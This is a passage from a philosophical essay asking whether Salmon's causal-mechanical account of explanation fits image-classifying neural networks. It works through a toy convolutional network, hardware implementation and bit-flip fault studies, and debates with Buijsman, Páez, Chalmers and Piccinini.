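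The layer fits the conserved-quantity definition less well. The pixels of the original image add up to 6, the V map to 4 and the H map to 0, and no law requires these totals to match. The centre pixel is used in eight sums and is still 1 afterwards, whereas a ball that sets eight others moving can't keep all its momentum. The zero point is also a matter of convention. Salmon wanted quantities with a natural zero, as electric charge has, but the standard preprocessing for ResNet-18 turns a red value of 0 into about −2.12. The chip that runs the network does move energy and charge, but those are properties of the hardware, not of the convolution as Erasmus and colleagues describe it.

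### Values between operations

The values that operations produce fit Salmon's definitions better than the operations do. After ReLU, the V map for the original image is 2, 0, 2, 0, and the computer stores it until the averaging step. If someone overwrites the first 2 with a 3, the 3 is there at every later moment until the averaging step uses it. No other operation has to act on it, and it arrives as the same 3. That is at-at transmission of a mark, at least as long as the memory holds its contents unaided. (Many memory chips have to keep refreshing what they store, which looks like the replenishment that Salmon excluded.)

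Stored weights last longer. If someone raises the top right weight of filter V from 1 to 2, it stays 2 for every later image. For the original image, the V map becomes 3, 1, 3, 1 and the probability of "vertical edge" rises to 0.998. Staying in one place doesn't disqualify a weight as a process, since Salmon counted a stationary billiard ball as one. But fixed weights alone can't explain why the network classified one mammogram as dense and the next as fatty.

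A signal passing from one operation to the next is the closest match to the ball travelling from the bat to the window. It arrives unchanged, and its value differs from image to image. For example, the 2 that ReLU produces in step 9 is the same 2 that goes into the average in step 11. The trace shows the value only at these two steps, but the at-at account requires it to be present at every point between them, which depends on the machine running the network.

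ResNet-18 has a longer example in five of its eight blocks, where the skip connection carries the block's input past two convolutions unchanged. If someone raises one of those input values from 3 to 4, it is still 4 when the network adds it to the result of the convolutions. These skip connections are therefore among the best candidates for causal processes in the network, but the published description omits them.

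On this reading, a network classifying an image resembles Salmon's gas molecule in that a value stays the same between the operations that change it. This favours swapping the labels in the published description, calling the signals causal processes and the convolutions the places where they meet.

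## Causal interactions, and whether weighted signals are such interactions

Erasmus and colleagues call the signals that pass between nodes and layers causal interactions. In Salmon's theory, interactions produce changes and processes carry them to other places and times. Salmon's *Causality: Production and Propagation* illustrates an interaction with a hammer blow that drives in a nail, and a process with a radio wave that brings music from a transmitter to someone's home. A signal between two nodes seems more like the radio wave, but Salmon's definitions of an interaction allow a stricter test of whether it is one.

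### Two processes, both changed

Two processes can cross without affecting each other, so Salmon needed a way to distinguish such crossings from interactions. Under his 1984 principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, a meeting of two processes is a causal interaction if it changes a characteristic of each, the changes last for some time afterwards, and each process would have kept its original characteristic if they had not met. In an example from Salmon's 1997 paper, a truck hits an overhanging branch. The truck drives on with a dented roof, and the branch keeps a scar.

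Salmon usually introduced processes first, but he considered interactions more basic. Marking a process requires an interaction, so a mistake about which things in a network are interactions would also affect the claim about processes.

Salmon also looked for a statistical sign of interaction. Suppose the balls on a pool table lie so that whenever the player sinks the eight ball, the cue ball almost certainly drops into another pocket. If each ball goes down in about half her attempts, both go down in nearly half, whereas both would go down in only about a quarter if the two events were independent. The correlation remains even when we count only the occasions when she took the shot, and Salmon thought this was typical of interactions. This sign can't identify interactions in a trained network, because the image and the weights fix every value. Every outcome then has a probability of 0 or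 1, and in that limit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interaction looks the same as two separate effects of a common cause. Salmon later advised against defining causal concepts statistically.

Salmon's later definition of an interaction, which comes from Dowe, is an intersection of processes that involves an exchange of a conserved quantity. At least one incoming process and one outgoing process must change in how much of the quantity they have, and the total must stay the same. Salmon applies this to a window that a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit at almost the same moment. The broken glass has far more momentum than the molecule had before the collision, but the ball had about as much as the glass and ball have together afterwards. Salmon can therefore conclude that the ball broke the window, and he does not need to consider what would have happened if the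 ball had missed.

Interactions come in three shapes, named after the lines they make on a diagram of space and time.

| Shape | Processes | Examples | Closest match in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Two in, two out | Two billiard balls collide | The two averages go in and the two scores come out |
| Y | One in, two out | A nucleus decays, a hen lays an egg | The V average goes to both scores |
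| λ | Two in, one out | An atom absorbs a photon, a snake eats a mouse | The two averages combine into one score |

Salmon admitted that in 1984 he had not known how to handle Y- and λ-shaped interactions. His principle compared each process before and after the meeting, but when a snake eats a mouse, the mouse does not continue as a process afterwards. The conserved-quantity definition covers this case because the snake gains the mouse's mass.

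### Signals and the places where they meet

In the small network, ReLU passes a 2 to the averaging step. Nothing meets this signal on the way, and its value doesn't change, so it is not an interaction by either definition.

Erasmus and colleagues may have been thinking of the nodes as the processes. A node lasts as long as the network does, and Salmon counted even a stationary object as a process. One node sending a signal to another might then count as an interaction between them, much as physicists say that charged particles interact by exchanging photons. But Salmon counted the emission of a photon as one interaction, its absorption as another, and the photon in between as a causal process. On that analysis, a signal in a network is a process with an interaction at each end.

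It therefore fits better to call the signals processes and the weighted sums interactions, rather than the reverse. Salmon was flexible about scale and was willing to treat a comet's collision with the Earth as an interaction between just two processes, so one could still treat a whole convolutional layer as a single process. But the interaction would then be the image entering the layer, and the signals leaving it would still be processes.

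The reversed labels also have an awkward case, ReLU, which changes signals one at a time. For the mirror image of the vertical edge, it turns a −2 into a 0 without any second signal. One could treat the fixed threshold of zero as the other process, but the threshold never changes.

### What happens to the numbers that meet

The weighted sums have a similar problem, because computing a sum doesn't change its inputs. After step 1, the pixels are still 0, 1, 0, 1 and the weights of filter V are still −1, 1, −1, 1. The step produces a new number, but nothing that corresponds to the dent in the truck or the scar on the branch.

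The other matches in the table fail for the same reason. A hen loses weight when it lays an egg, but the V average of 1 goes to both scores at full value. A snake uses up the mouse it eats, but the averages that make up one score remain available for the other.

The last layer does have one feature of an exchange, a conserved total, but only because of the weights it happens to have. The averages going in are 1 and 0, the scores coming out are 2 and −1, and both pairs add up to 1. The totals match for every image, since (2V − H) + (2H − V) = V + H. Two balls exchanging momentum also conserve their total, and momentum, like these scores, can be negative. But changing the 2 in the "vertical edge" score to a 3 makes the scores 3 and −1, which doubles their total.

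The word "filter" can also mislead here. Salmon's 1980 paper *Probabilistic Causality*, quoted in *Journal Quote of the Day*, gives a ray of white light meeting a red filter as an example of an interaction. The light comes out red, and the filter absorbs some of its energy and warms slightly. But a network's filter has the same weights after a classification as before. Images change the weights only during training, so a training step is closer to a two-sided interaction than a classification is.

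One could relax the definition so that only one process has to change. Erasmus and colleagues require only that processes interact, "resulting in a modified structure", and don't say that both must be modified. Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* likewise summarises Salmon's view without requiring both to change. Some steps in real software meet this weaker condition. At a skip connection, PyTorch's ResNet-18 adds the input to the convolutions' result and stores the sum in place of that result, so an input of 3 changes a result of −1 to 2 but remains 3 itself. In a collision, however, both balls change because one gains the momentum that the other loses, and this allowed Salmon to trace the broken window to the ball instead of the molecule. The weaker condition doesn't require such a transfer, and none occurs between the 3 and the −1.

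Woodward also found it unclear how Salmon's model, which deals with individual processes that meet two at a time, applies to systems with very many interactions, such as a gas. A single sum in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 4,608 products. One can treat this sum as a chain of pairwise meetings by keeping a running total that each product modifies, but the chain depends on the order of addition. In step 1 the products are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the running total goes 0, 1, 1, 2. In the opposite order it goes 1, 1, 2, 2. Both orders give the same result, and the network's design gives no reason to prefer one set of intermediate interactions to the other.

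### Sound waves that cross

Erasmus and colleagues give noise cancellation as an example of a causal interaction, since a sound wave interferes with an inverted copy of itself. Salmon, however, wrote in both 1994 and 1997 that when two light waves cross, they interfere where they overlap and then continue as if nothing had happened. Because the waves exchange no energy or other conserved quantity, he concluded that this "is not an interaction".

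He was writing about light, but ordinary sound behaves the same way. According to *Beyond Anti-Noise* (Cheer and Langfeldt, 2024), sound waves that pass through the same space add up, to a good approximation in everyday situations. If one wave raises the pressure at a point and another lowers it by the same amount, the point is quiet. Elsewhere the same two waves may reinforce each other. Neither wave changes the other, which is why two conversations can cross at a dinner table and both remain intelligible.

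The interaction in noise cancellation takes place at the loudspeaker. Cheer and Langfeldt describe a duct with a noise source and, further along, a loudspeaker that cancels the noise beyond it. The loudspeaker reflects the energy of the noise as a rigid wall would, so the energy doesn't disappear where the waves overlap, and the pressure doubles at some points between the source and the loudspeaker. A pair of loudspeakers can instead absorb the energy, which flows into one of them. University of Illinois Physics Van's *Noise-cancelling Headphones* (2015) explains that when the pressure near the ear is high, the headphone's diaphragm has to pull back from the ear to cancel it. So a causal-mechanical explanation of the quiet has to include the loudspeaker, because citing only the two waves and their interference leaves out the interaction.

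A node's weighted sum is like the crossing of two waves in that the signals add up and none of them changes. Salmon denied that crossing waves interact for this reason, so the comparison is less helpful than it first appears. The total of two waves also exists only where they overlap, whereas a node's total goes on to later layers. A microphone at the crossing point would be a closer match because it registers the total pressure and sends it on, but it takes a little energy from the waves, while a node takes nothing from its inputs.

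### The silent filter

For the image with the vertical edge, filter H has an average of 0, but the output still depends on it. If someone sets the H average to 1 and leaves the V average at 1, both scores become 1 and the probability of "vertical edge" falls from 0.953 to 0.5. The network therefore produced its original output partly because the H average was 0.

The published description may not be able to include this reason. Erasmus and colleagues say that in nodes with thresholds, the weights can determine whether a node sends a signal, and ReLU works like a threshold at zero. If H sends no signal, it contributes no causal interaction in their sense, so H would not appear in a list of the processes and interactions behind the output.

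Causation by omission is a problem for theories like Salmon's, which require a physical connection between cause and effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone fails to water a plant and it dies. No physical process connects the failure to the death. If the failure still caused the death, these theories are wrong.

Double prevention, in which someone removes a thing that would have prevented an effect, raises the same problem. Suppose a person stops someone who was about to prevent an accident. The accident then happens, although nothing need have passed from the person who interfered to the accident.

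The small network also has a case of double prevention. Darkening the top row of the image leaves a bright 2×2 square in the lower right corner. The V average then falls to 0.75, the H average rises to 0.75, and the two classes tie. The two bright pixels in the original top row therefore favour "vertical edge" both by raising V and by preventing H from responding to the centre row. Fixing H at 0 separates the two effects.

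| Case | V | H | Scores, vertical and horizontal | Probability of "vertical edge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1 | 0 | 2 and −1 | 0.953 |
| Original image, H set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Top row dark | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Top row dark, H held at 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 and −0.75 | 0.905 |

When the top row goes dark, the gap between the scores falls from 3 to 0. The change in V accounts for 0.75 of this and the change in H for the other 2.25. So three quarters of these two pixels' effect on the gap comes from keeping H inactive. The same problem can arise in any network with negative weights.

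David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions are causes like any others, which would refute process theories. Ned Hall thinks there are two concepts of causation. Dowe denies that omissions are genuine causes and calls them quasi-causes. On his account, an omission quasi-causes an effect if an actual process caused the effect and the omitted event would have prevented the effect by interacting with that process. For example, being careful not to bump a pool table quasi-causes a ball to drop into a pocket, because the ball's motion took it there and a bump would have diverted it.

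In the small network, V's signal corresponds to the rolling ball, and a signal from H would correspond to the bump. If H's average were 1, the scores would only tie, but if it were 2, the scores would be 0 and 3 and the network would answer "horizontal edge". Dowe's account therefore covers the silent filter, if the weighted sum counts as an interaction. It also reintroduces statements about what would have happened, which Salmon had revised his theory to avoid.

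Schaffer has two objections to quasi-causation. First, Dowe's theory covers causation in the actual world, but his definition of quasi-causation depends on what would have caused what in other circumstances, where the conservation laws might not hold. Second, Dowe grants that quasi-causation plays the same part as causation in explanations and decisions, so Schaffer thinks it has the better claim to be called causation. The first objection is less pressing for a network than for a plant, because anyone can run the network again with H set to 1 and record what happens under the actual laws of physics. The second is harder to answer here, because an explanation of why the network chose "vertical edge" has to include H's inactivity, whether or not philosophers call it a cause.

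Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Reiber, replaces the negative fact with the positive facts that made it true. For the plant, this would mean describing the dry soil and what happened in the roots. A trace already contains the corresponding facts for H, from the bright pixels that cancel out in each of its sums to the 0 that goes into the score. This chain has no gap as long as a 0 counts as a signal like any other number.

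Whether the explanation contains an omission can depend on the software. Ordinary programs multiply by 0 as they would by any other number, but some programs skip multiplications by 0 to save time. In a program that skips them, there may be no step that carries H's 0 to the score. The explanation would then contain an omission that it doesn't contain with an ordinary program, even though the image, the weights and the output are the same.

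## Whether the causal chain is in the network or in the computer

Two computers can run the same network on the same image through different steps. For example, one program may skip multiplications by zero while another carries them out. Only the arithmetic is the same in both. Some philosophers conclude that the network is the arithmetic and that causation happens only in the computers. If so, Erasmus and colleagues have described a calculation in causal language, and swapping the labels "process" and "interaction" won't change that.

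### The network as an abstract object

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman makes this case in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. His argument has four steps:

1. A trained network is a piece of software that approximates a mathematical function from inputs to outputs.
2. Software is an abstract specification. People create it for a purpose and machines can carry it out, but it isn't identical to any machine that does.
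3. Abstract objects have no causes or effects, strictly speaking.
4. So a network contains no causal processes or interactions, and a causal-mechanical explanation doesn't apply to it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Buijsman supports it mainly on the grounds that software has a standard of correctness. If a laptop's memory fails and the small network's answer comes out as "horizontal edge", we say that the laptop ran the network wrongly, not that the network has changed. An implementation gives the same answers as the network only if the code has no bugs and the hardware doesn't malfunction. Buijsman concludes from this condition that the network and its implementation are different things.

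He doesn't deny that a computer goes through a causal process when it classifies an image. But he argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function, and that the chip's activity is only a means of calculating it.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what is being explained. "The network classified this image as a vertical edge" can mean that the function assigns a higher score to "vertical edge" for these nine pixels. That is a mathematical fact, which would be true even if no computer had ever run the network, and Salmon's account can't explain it any more than it can explain why 7 is a prime number. The sentence can also mean that on a certain day a certain computer took in these pixels and displayed "vertical edge", which is an event, the kind of thing Salmon's account is about.

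Erasmus and colleagues want to explain why a system in a hospital assigned a class to a mammogram, and that assignment is most naturally understood as an event. Buijsman's argument shows that the processes in a causal explanation of this event have to be physical, not that the event has no such explanation. A convolution can therefore appear in the explanation only as a description of something the hardware did.

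The two readings differ when a memory fault makes the laptop display "horizontal edge" even though the function still assigns "vertical edge". The mathematics of the function cannot explain the displayed label.

### Where the direction of explanation comes from

Buijsman still wants to explain outputs, so he replaces causes with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been different. This creates a problem with direction, because we explain a network's output by its input and never the reverse, yet mathematical equations can be read in either direction.

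The last layer of the small network is a good example. Its scores are 2V − H and 2H − V, where V and H are the two averages. One can also recover the averages from the scores:

V = (2 × vertical score + horizontal score) / 3

H = (vertical score + 2 × horizontal score) / 3

With scores of 2 and −1, these give V = 1 and H = 0, as in the trace. Mathematically, the scores and the averages determine each other.

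Some philosophers reply that dependence usually runs clearly in only one direction, because a given change in the input leads to one output, whereas many input changes could have led to a given change in the output. Buijsman, following Marc Lange, doubts that this is enough, because once we describe a situation in enough detail, there is often a single closest way things could have been different. Existing software can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, which gives a definite dependence from output to input.

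Buijsman's own solution relies on the order of execution. In any implementation, the machine has to compute the averages before the scores. Overwriting the vertical score with a 5 while the program is running leaves the averages in memory at 1 and 0, but overwriting an average before the last layer runs changes the scores. Buijsman suggests that relying on this asymmetry of causation in concrete implementations is enough.

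This brings back much of what Buijsman set out to remove. If the direction of an explanation comes from causation in machines, an explanation of an output depends on physical causes for one of its essential features. He could not avoid this by replying that the specification itself contains the order, since it lists the averages before the scores. A list can be written in any order, and this one is an order of dependence because of what happens when a machine follows it. He also accepts that the solution doesn't cover every explanation involving networks. For instance, a theorem showing that no classifier can satisfy certain standards of fairness at once has no steps to execute.

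### The charge of analogy

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, attacks the causal-mechanical description more directly, as part of a wider charge that calling such networks scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. He calls its causal language "purely analogical". The argument runs as follows:

1. On Salmon's account, causal processes transmit marks or structure through space and time, and interactions obey conservation laws.
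2. What nodes pass on are approximations of real numbers, which aren't physical quantities.
3. So describing a network in terms of causal processes is only an analogy.
4. An explanation has to be true, and an analogy isn't a true description of its target.

Páez then considers whether the missing causes are in the hardware. He agrees that the circuits contain genuine causal processes, but holds that nobody could match them to the operations in the network's hidden layers (those between input and output). Citing the philosopher Juan Durán, he adds that each run of an algorithm uses a different set of physical elements, so the physical interactions don't determine a computational result.

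Durán's observation is correct about computers, which may store the V average in one part of memory today and in another tomorrow. But Salmon explains single events, and a single classification involves only one set of parts. Two shots on two pool tables also involve different balls, and each shot has its own explanation. The observation is a bigger problem for anyone who wants one physical explanation to cover every run of the network on this image. No such explanation exists, because the runs share a pattern but not a set of parts.

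The claim about matching is harder to accept. A programmer who stores the V average in memory can look up its address, and a compiler has to assign each value to a place where the chip can find it. If nobody could match physical states to numbers, nobody could build a working computer. Nobody could follow all the circuits by eye through the 1.8 billion multiply-adds of ResNet-18, but only because there are so many operations.

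### When a machine runs a network

Philosophers of computation use the term "implementation" for the relation between a computation and the machine that carries it out. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires pairing physical states with computational states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the physical state paired with the first reliably causes the physical state paired with the second. If a computational state has several components, each normally needs its own region of the system. Chalmers includes neural networks among the computations this account covers.

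The word "reliably" excludes pairings that work only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, its temperature rising one degree at a time through four values. If we label these values 0, 1, 0, 1, they match the steps of a computation that alternates between two states. On a causal account like Chalmers's, the rock isn't carrying out this computation, because the sun is heating it and one temperature doesn't cause the next.

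John Searle argued that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers replies that the pairing of physical states with computational states must hold for every state the computation could be in, including those that never occur. Even if the small network's pixels could only be 0 or 1, there would be 512 possible images, and a machine running the network would have to go through the right steps for all of them. A wall whose molecules happened to match the trace for one image would almost certainly fail on the other 511.

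Chalmers grants that one machine can implement many computations at once, as his own computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock. The choice of description therefore depends partly on our interests, but whether a particular machine is running a particular network still has an objective answer.

His account doesn't answer Buijsman's point about malfunctions. If a faulty laptop gives the wrong class, its causal structure mirrors some other computation, and nothing in the definition makes this a mistake. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account deals with the point better. He holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of handling certain states according to rules, and that a computer is faulty when its parts fail to perform their functions. Hearts are physical objects and can also malfunction, so a standard of correctness doesn't require an abstract network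 in addition to the machine.

Piccinini's account also offers a different reading of step 2 of Buijsman's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an abstract description of a physical system describes a concrete system but omits some details, and it needn't describe an abstract object. On this reading, "the V average is 1" is a statement about the laptop that leaves out the voltages. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Piccinini's book *Physical Computation* finds it plausible that such mechanistic descriptions have causal or explanatory priority in many artificial computing systems, but is less sure about minds.

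Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the idea of mirroring more exact. They compare a detailed model L with a simpler model H, and require that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Here τ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one, and ω does the same for interventions. Changing something in L, running it and translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the change first and running H.

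In one of their examples, L is a small ReLU network with four inputs, and H is a logic circuit that checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether these two answers agree. The same test works one level down, with a computer's memory as L and the small network as H. Suppose someone writes the bit pattern for 1 into the place that holds the H average, then lets the computer finish its run. The stored probability of "vertical edge" is then 0.5, the same result as setting that average to 1 on paper. If every such change gives a match, the computer is running the network in a strict sense.

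A computer can pass this test for one version of a network and fail it for another that gives the same outputs. Folding batch normalisation into a convolution can cause this. Suppose folding gives filter V a bias of −1, and the chip starts each sum at −1. The running total for the first position is then −1, 0, 0, 1, so no part of the machine holds the 2 from step 1. A trace of the unfolded network would include that 2, even though it had no physical counterpart in the run. A causal explanation therefore has to trace the program that actually ran.

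None of these definitions uses Salmon's idea of a cause. They rely on what reliably follows from what, or on what would happen if something changed, and Salmon had tried to keep such counterfactuals out of his theory. But by defining implementation, they explain how a trace of numbers can be a true description of the charges and currents in a chip, which are physical processes by Salmon's later standard of conserved quantities.

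### A convolution on a chip

Before a convolution begins, the chip's memory holds the pixels and weights as patterns of bits. Each bit is a physical state, such as the presence or absence of charge in a memory cell. The chip copies the values it needs into registers, which are small, fast storage locations next to the arithmetic circuits. A multiply-accumulate unit then multiplies a pixel by a weight and adds the product to a running total in another register, the accumulator. When the sum is complete, the chip writes it back to memory, where the next operation can read it.

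Graphics processors, or GPUs, have many such units working in parallel. For filter V in the small network, four accumulators could handle the four positions together:

| Weight | Pixels at the four positions | Accumulators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −1 (top left) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 0, −1 |
| 1 (top right) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| −1 (bottom left) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
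| 1 (bottom right) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |

Steps 1 to 4 of the trace therefore finish at the same moment, and the accumulators go through intermediate values that the trace doesn't list. Unlike the pixels and weights, the accumulators change during the process. Each step replaces one physical state with another, and an electrical signal carries the result to the part of the chip that uses it next.

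The physical pattern that stores a number does not resemble the number's size. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 1 has seven bits set and 2 has only one. Páez is right that no physical quantity in the chip is itself the signal. But a bit pattern is still a physical state, and what the circuits do next depends on which pattern it is.

### Flipped bits

Engineers who study hardware reliability need to know how faults in a computer's circuits affect its output. Radiation or a faulty transistor can change a stored bit, and the computer may then give a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. They study it by introducing errors on purpose and tracking how far the effects travel, which is close to Salmon's method of marking a process.

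*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes one such method. Large language models (LLMs) are networks that process text. Like convolutional networks, they depend heavily on matrix multiplication, which takes up 42.8% to 96.6% of their total execution time. A tool flips chosen bits in an input register just before a GPU's multiply-accumulate instruction and restores the register just afterwards, so only the result of that instruction carries the error onward. The experiments are stress tests that use more frequent errors than large training systems normally have, so they give little evidence of how often such errors occur.

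*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) follows errors from a register to a finished answer. Its tool flips a bit in the accumulator of a running GPU's matrix unit. In 20 hardware trials with single-bit errors, two detection methods each found every error, and the correction method repaired all 20. One of the detection methods missed all ten errors confined to a single row of the result, as it did in software simulations. A further experiment tests when one flipped accumulator bit spoils a language model's answer, using 43 medical exam questions the model had answered correctly and 86 trials for each group of bit positions.

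These experiments require matching hardware events to network operations. The tool has to identify which register holds the result of which multiplication, and the agreement between hardware and simulation suggests that it does.

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that in earlier work on convolutional networks, errors in the high exponent bits of weights had disproportionately large effects on the output, and a single flip in a weight's most significant bits could make the output nearly random.

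Flipping one bit in the small network shows why. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits that give its digits. The table shows what happens when the network processes the image of the vertical edge and one bit flips in a stored average just before the last layer uses it.

| Average | Bit that flips | New value | Probability of "vertical edge" |
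|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1 | Sign | −1 | 0.047 |
| V = 1 | Highest exponent bit | infinity | undefined |
| V = 1 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 | 0.818 |
| V = 1 | Highest fraction bit | 1.5 | 0.989 |
| V = 1 | Lowest fraction bit | 1.00000012 | 0.953 |
| H = 0 | Sign | −0 | 0.953 |
| H = 0 | Highest exponent bit | 2 | 0.047 |

The two averages take up 64 bits in total, and flipping any one of 62 of them leaves "vertical edge" with the higher score. Flipping either of the other two, V's sign bit or H's highest exponent bit, changes the class.

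The result is very different if the chip stores the sums as 32-bit whole numbers, as many chips do for networks converted to lower-precision arithmetic. The top left sum for filter H is 0. Apart from the sign bit, 28 of its bits are worth 8 or more, and flipping any one of them raises the H average to at least 2 and changes the class. (A real chip may limit large values before the next layer, which would reduce the damage.) So even for the same network, image and filter, how easily a bit flip changes the class can depend on how the hardware stores zero.

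Treating hardware faults as single-bit flips is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Of those that flipped bits, only a minority flipped just one. A fault in one gate can therefore change several bits of a value in the network at once, and someone who knows only the network's architecture couldn't tell which changes are likely.

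A further complication is that different makes of GPU run the same program through different instructions. *BitIR* (2026) introduces a method for testing whether the same error has the same effect on each. The method flips one bit at a chosen point in the program before the software translates the program for a particular make of chip, then compares the output with that of an error-free run. It tries every matching point instead of a random sample. Comparing the chips makes sense only because a point in the program corresponds to something on each one, even though the physical parts differ. Durán describes this situation, and engineers can still trace the error in each case.

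### Currents and light

A neural network can run on an analogue computer instead of a digital chip. An analogue computer represents numbers by quantities that can vary continuously. In some analogue designs, the network's signals are electric currents and each weight is the conductance of a resistor, which is how easily it lets current through. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, so the resistor multiplies the voltage by the weight. Several resistors feed into one wire, where their currents add up.

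Filter V needs two such wires because a conductance can't be negative. One collects current for the two weights of 1 and the other for the two weights of −1, and the circuit subtracts the second total from the first. For the top left patch (0, 1, 0, 1), the wires carry 2 and 0 units of current, which gives 2. For the top right patch (1, 1, 1, 1), they carry 2 units each, which gives 0. A digital chip would store this 0 as 32 zero bits, whereas this circuit represents it with two equal currents.

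Páez's reason for calling the causal language analogical doesn't apply to this machine. Its signals are physical quantities, and they combine because charge that flows into a wire has to flow out. The sum is therefore an interaction in Salmon's later sense, with several processes coming in and one going out. Even the weights change a little, because current warms the resistors, much as a beam of white light warms Salmon's red filter.

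In an optical network, the signals are beams of light. A weight can be a partly transparent element that lets through a fixed share of a beam, and a detector can add several beams by absorbing their light and producing a current that depends on the total. Salmon gives absorption as an example of an interaction, but he does not count beams merely crossing as one.

The digital, analogue and optical machines could all have the same weights and put the image in the same class. Salmon would have to explain the three events differently, because different processes led to them. If we want to say that all three machines classified the image for the same reason, that reason has to be at the level of the network.

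### Reading the weights

Páez has another objection, which would apply even if a network were a physical thing. He directs it at the deductive-nomological version, but any explanation that cites a network's weights is open to it:

1. A true explanation has to describe the network that actually produced the output.
2. Many different settings of the weights can give equally accurate results, so the data don't single out one setting.
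3. Nobody has direct access to the hidden layers, so nobody can check which setting the network has.
4. So nobody can give a true explanation of the output.

The small network shows that the second step is correct. If we double all four weights of filter V and halve the two weights that the last layer applies to the V average, the V map becomes 4, 0, 4, 0 and its average becomes 2. The scores are still 1×2 − 0 = 2 and 2×0 − 0.5×2 = −1. The two networks give the same scores for every image, but their traces differ, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the first sum was 2 or 4.

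The third step is false for anyone who has the model. The weights are in a file, and a programmer can print them, along with every signal in a run. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would settle its parameters. Páez confuses this with whether someone who has the model can read its parameters, which they can do even if no amount of data would settle them.

According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers' access to artificial networks is limited only by the computing power their tools require. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further, calling observations of these networks exact and experiments on them perfectly reproducible. Like Buijsman, they describe networks as mathematical objects, but they don't see this as a reason to give up on causal explanations of them.

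Páez's objection does apply to people who can't open the file. A hospital that sends scans to a company's server and receives only a class can't check an explanation that cites weights. But the company can, so the problem is access. Outsiders can sometimes get around this lack of access. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Breier and colleagues used a laser to cause faults in a chip running a network, and later showed that flipping sign bits can help an attacker reconstruct the network's parameters.

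If a bit flips after the chip has loaded a weight, a trace based on the weight file is false even though the file is correct. Checking the run itself would require reading the values from the chip's memory or repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

### Where the explanation may stop

Erasmus and colleagues justify staying at the level of the architecture with an idea from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, whose work shaped the new mechanist account. A description of a mechanism "bottoms out" when it reaches parts that the discipline treats as fundamental or unproblematic. A biologist explaining how a cell makes a protein can mention that molecules bind to each other and leave the binding to physicists. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that people who work with image classifiers treat hardware the same way. They add that circuit diagrams can be simplified into networks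 of nodes and edges, so the hardware and the architecture are connected in principle.

This reasoning suits the new mechanist account, where the right level depends partly on the discipline. It isn't enough on its own for Salmon's account, because whether something is a physical process doesn't depend on where a discipline stops its explanations. If convolutions were abstract objects, no convention among engineers would give them effects. The reasoning works much better when combined with Piccinini's view of abstract descriptions. If "the V average is 1" is already a statement about the machine, then stopping at the architecture only leaves out detail, as Salmon does when he describes a billiard ball without its molecules.

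Flipped bits are an obvious case of the exception Erasmus and colleagues allow, where a classification depends on the hardware. If H's highest exponent bit flips, the trace contains an average of 0 in step 12 but a 2 where step 13 reads it, and only the memory cell explains the change.

Hardware can also matter when it works correctly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the last digit of a sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Chips that divide up a sum differently can therefore produce slightly different scores. This almost never changes the class, but if the scores for "scattered areas of density" and "heterogeneously dense" are nearly equal, two working computers with the same weights could rate the same mammogram differently. An explanation of the disagreement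 would have to include the order in which each chip added its products.

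## What the chain leaves out: which features made the difference

Even a trace that records the order in which a chip added its products doesn't distinguish the numbers that determined the class from those that made no difference to it. A feature of a cause is explanatorily relevant to an outcome if the outcome depends on that feature. Salmon's critics objected that tracing processes and interactions doesn't reveal which features are relevant, and he eventually agreed.

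### Momentum and chalk

The example of the chalked cue ball comes from Hitchcock's *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995). A player's cue strikes the cue ball, which rolls into the eight ball and knocks it into a corner pocket. This history doesn't distinguish the cue ball's momentum, which mattered to the result, from its blue spot of chalk, which didn't.

We can't identify the relevant features by asking which ones make the ball's path a causal process. The mark theory only requires a causal process to be able to carry some mark, and the ball acquired both the spot and the momentum from the cue and kept both. Hitchcock's diagnosis is that Salmon's account connects regions of space and time, whereas relevance holds between properties. If we call the rolling ball a causal process, we imply that some of its later properties depend on some of its earlier ones, but we don't say which.

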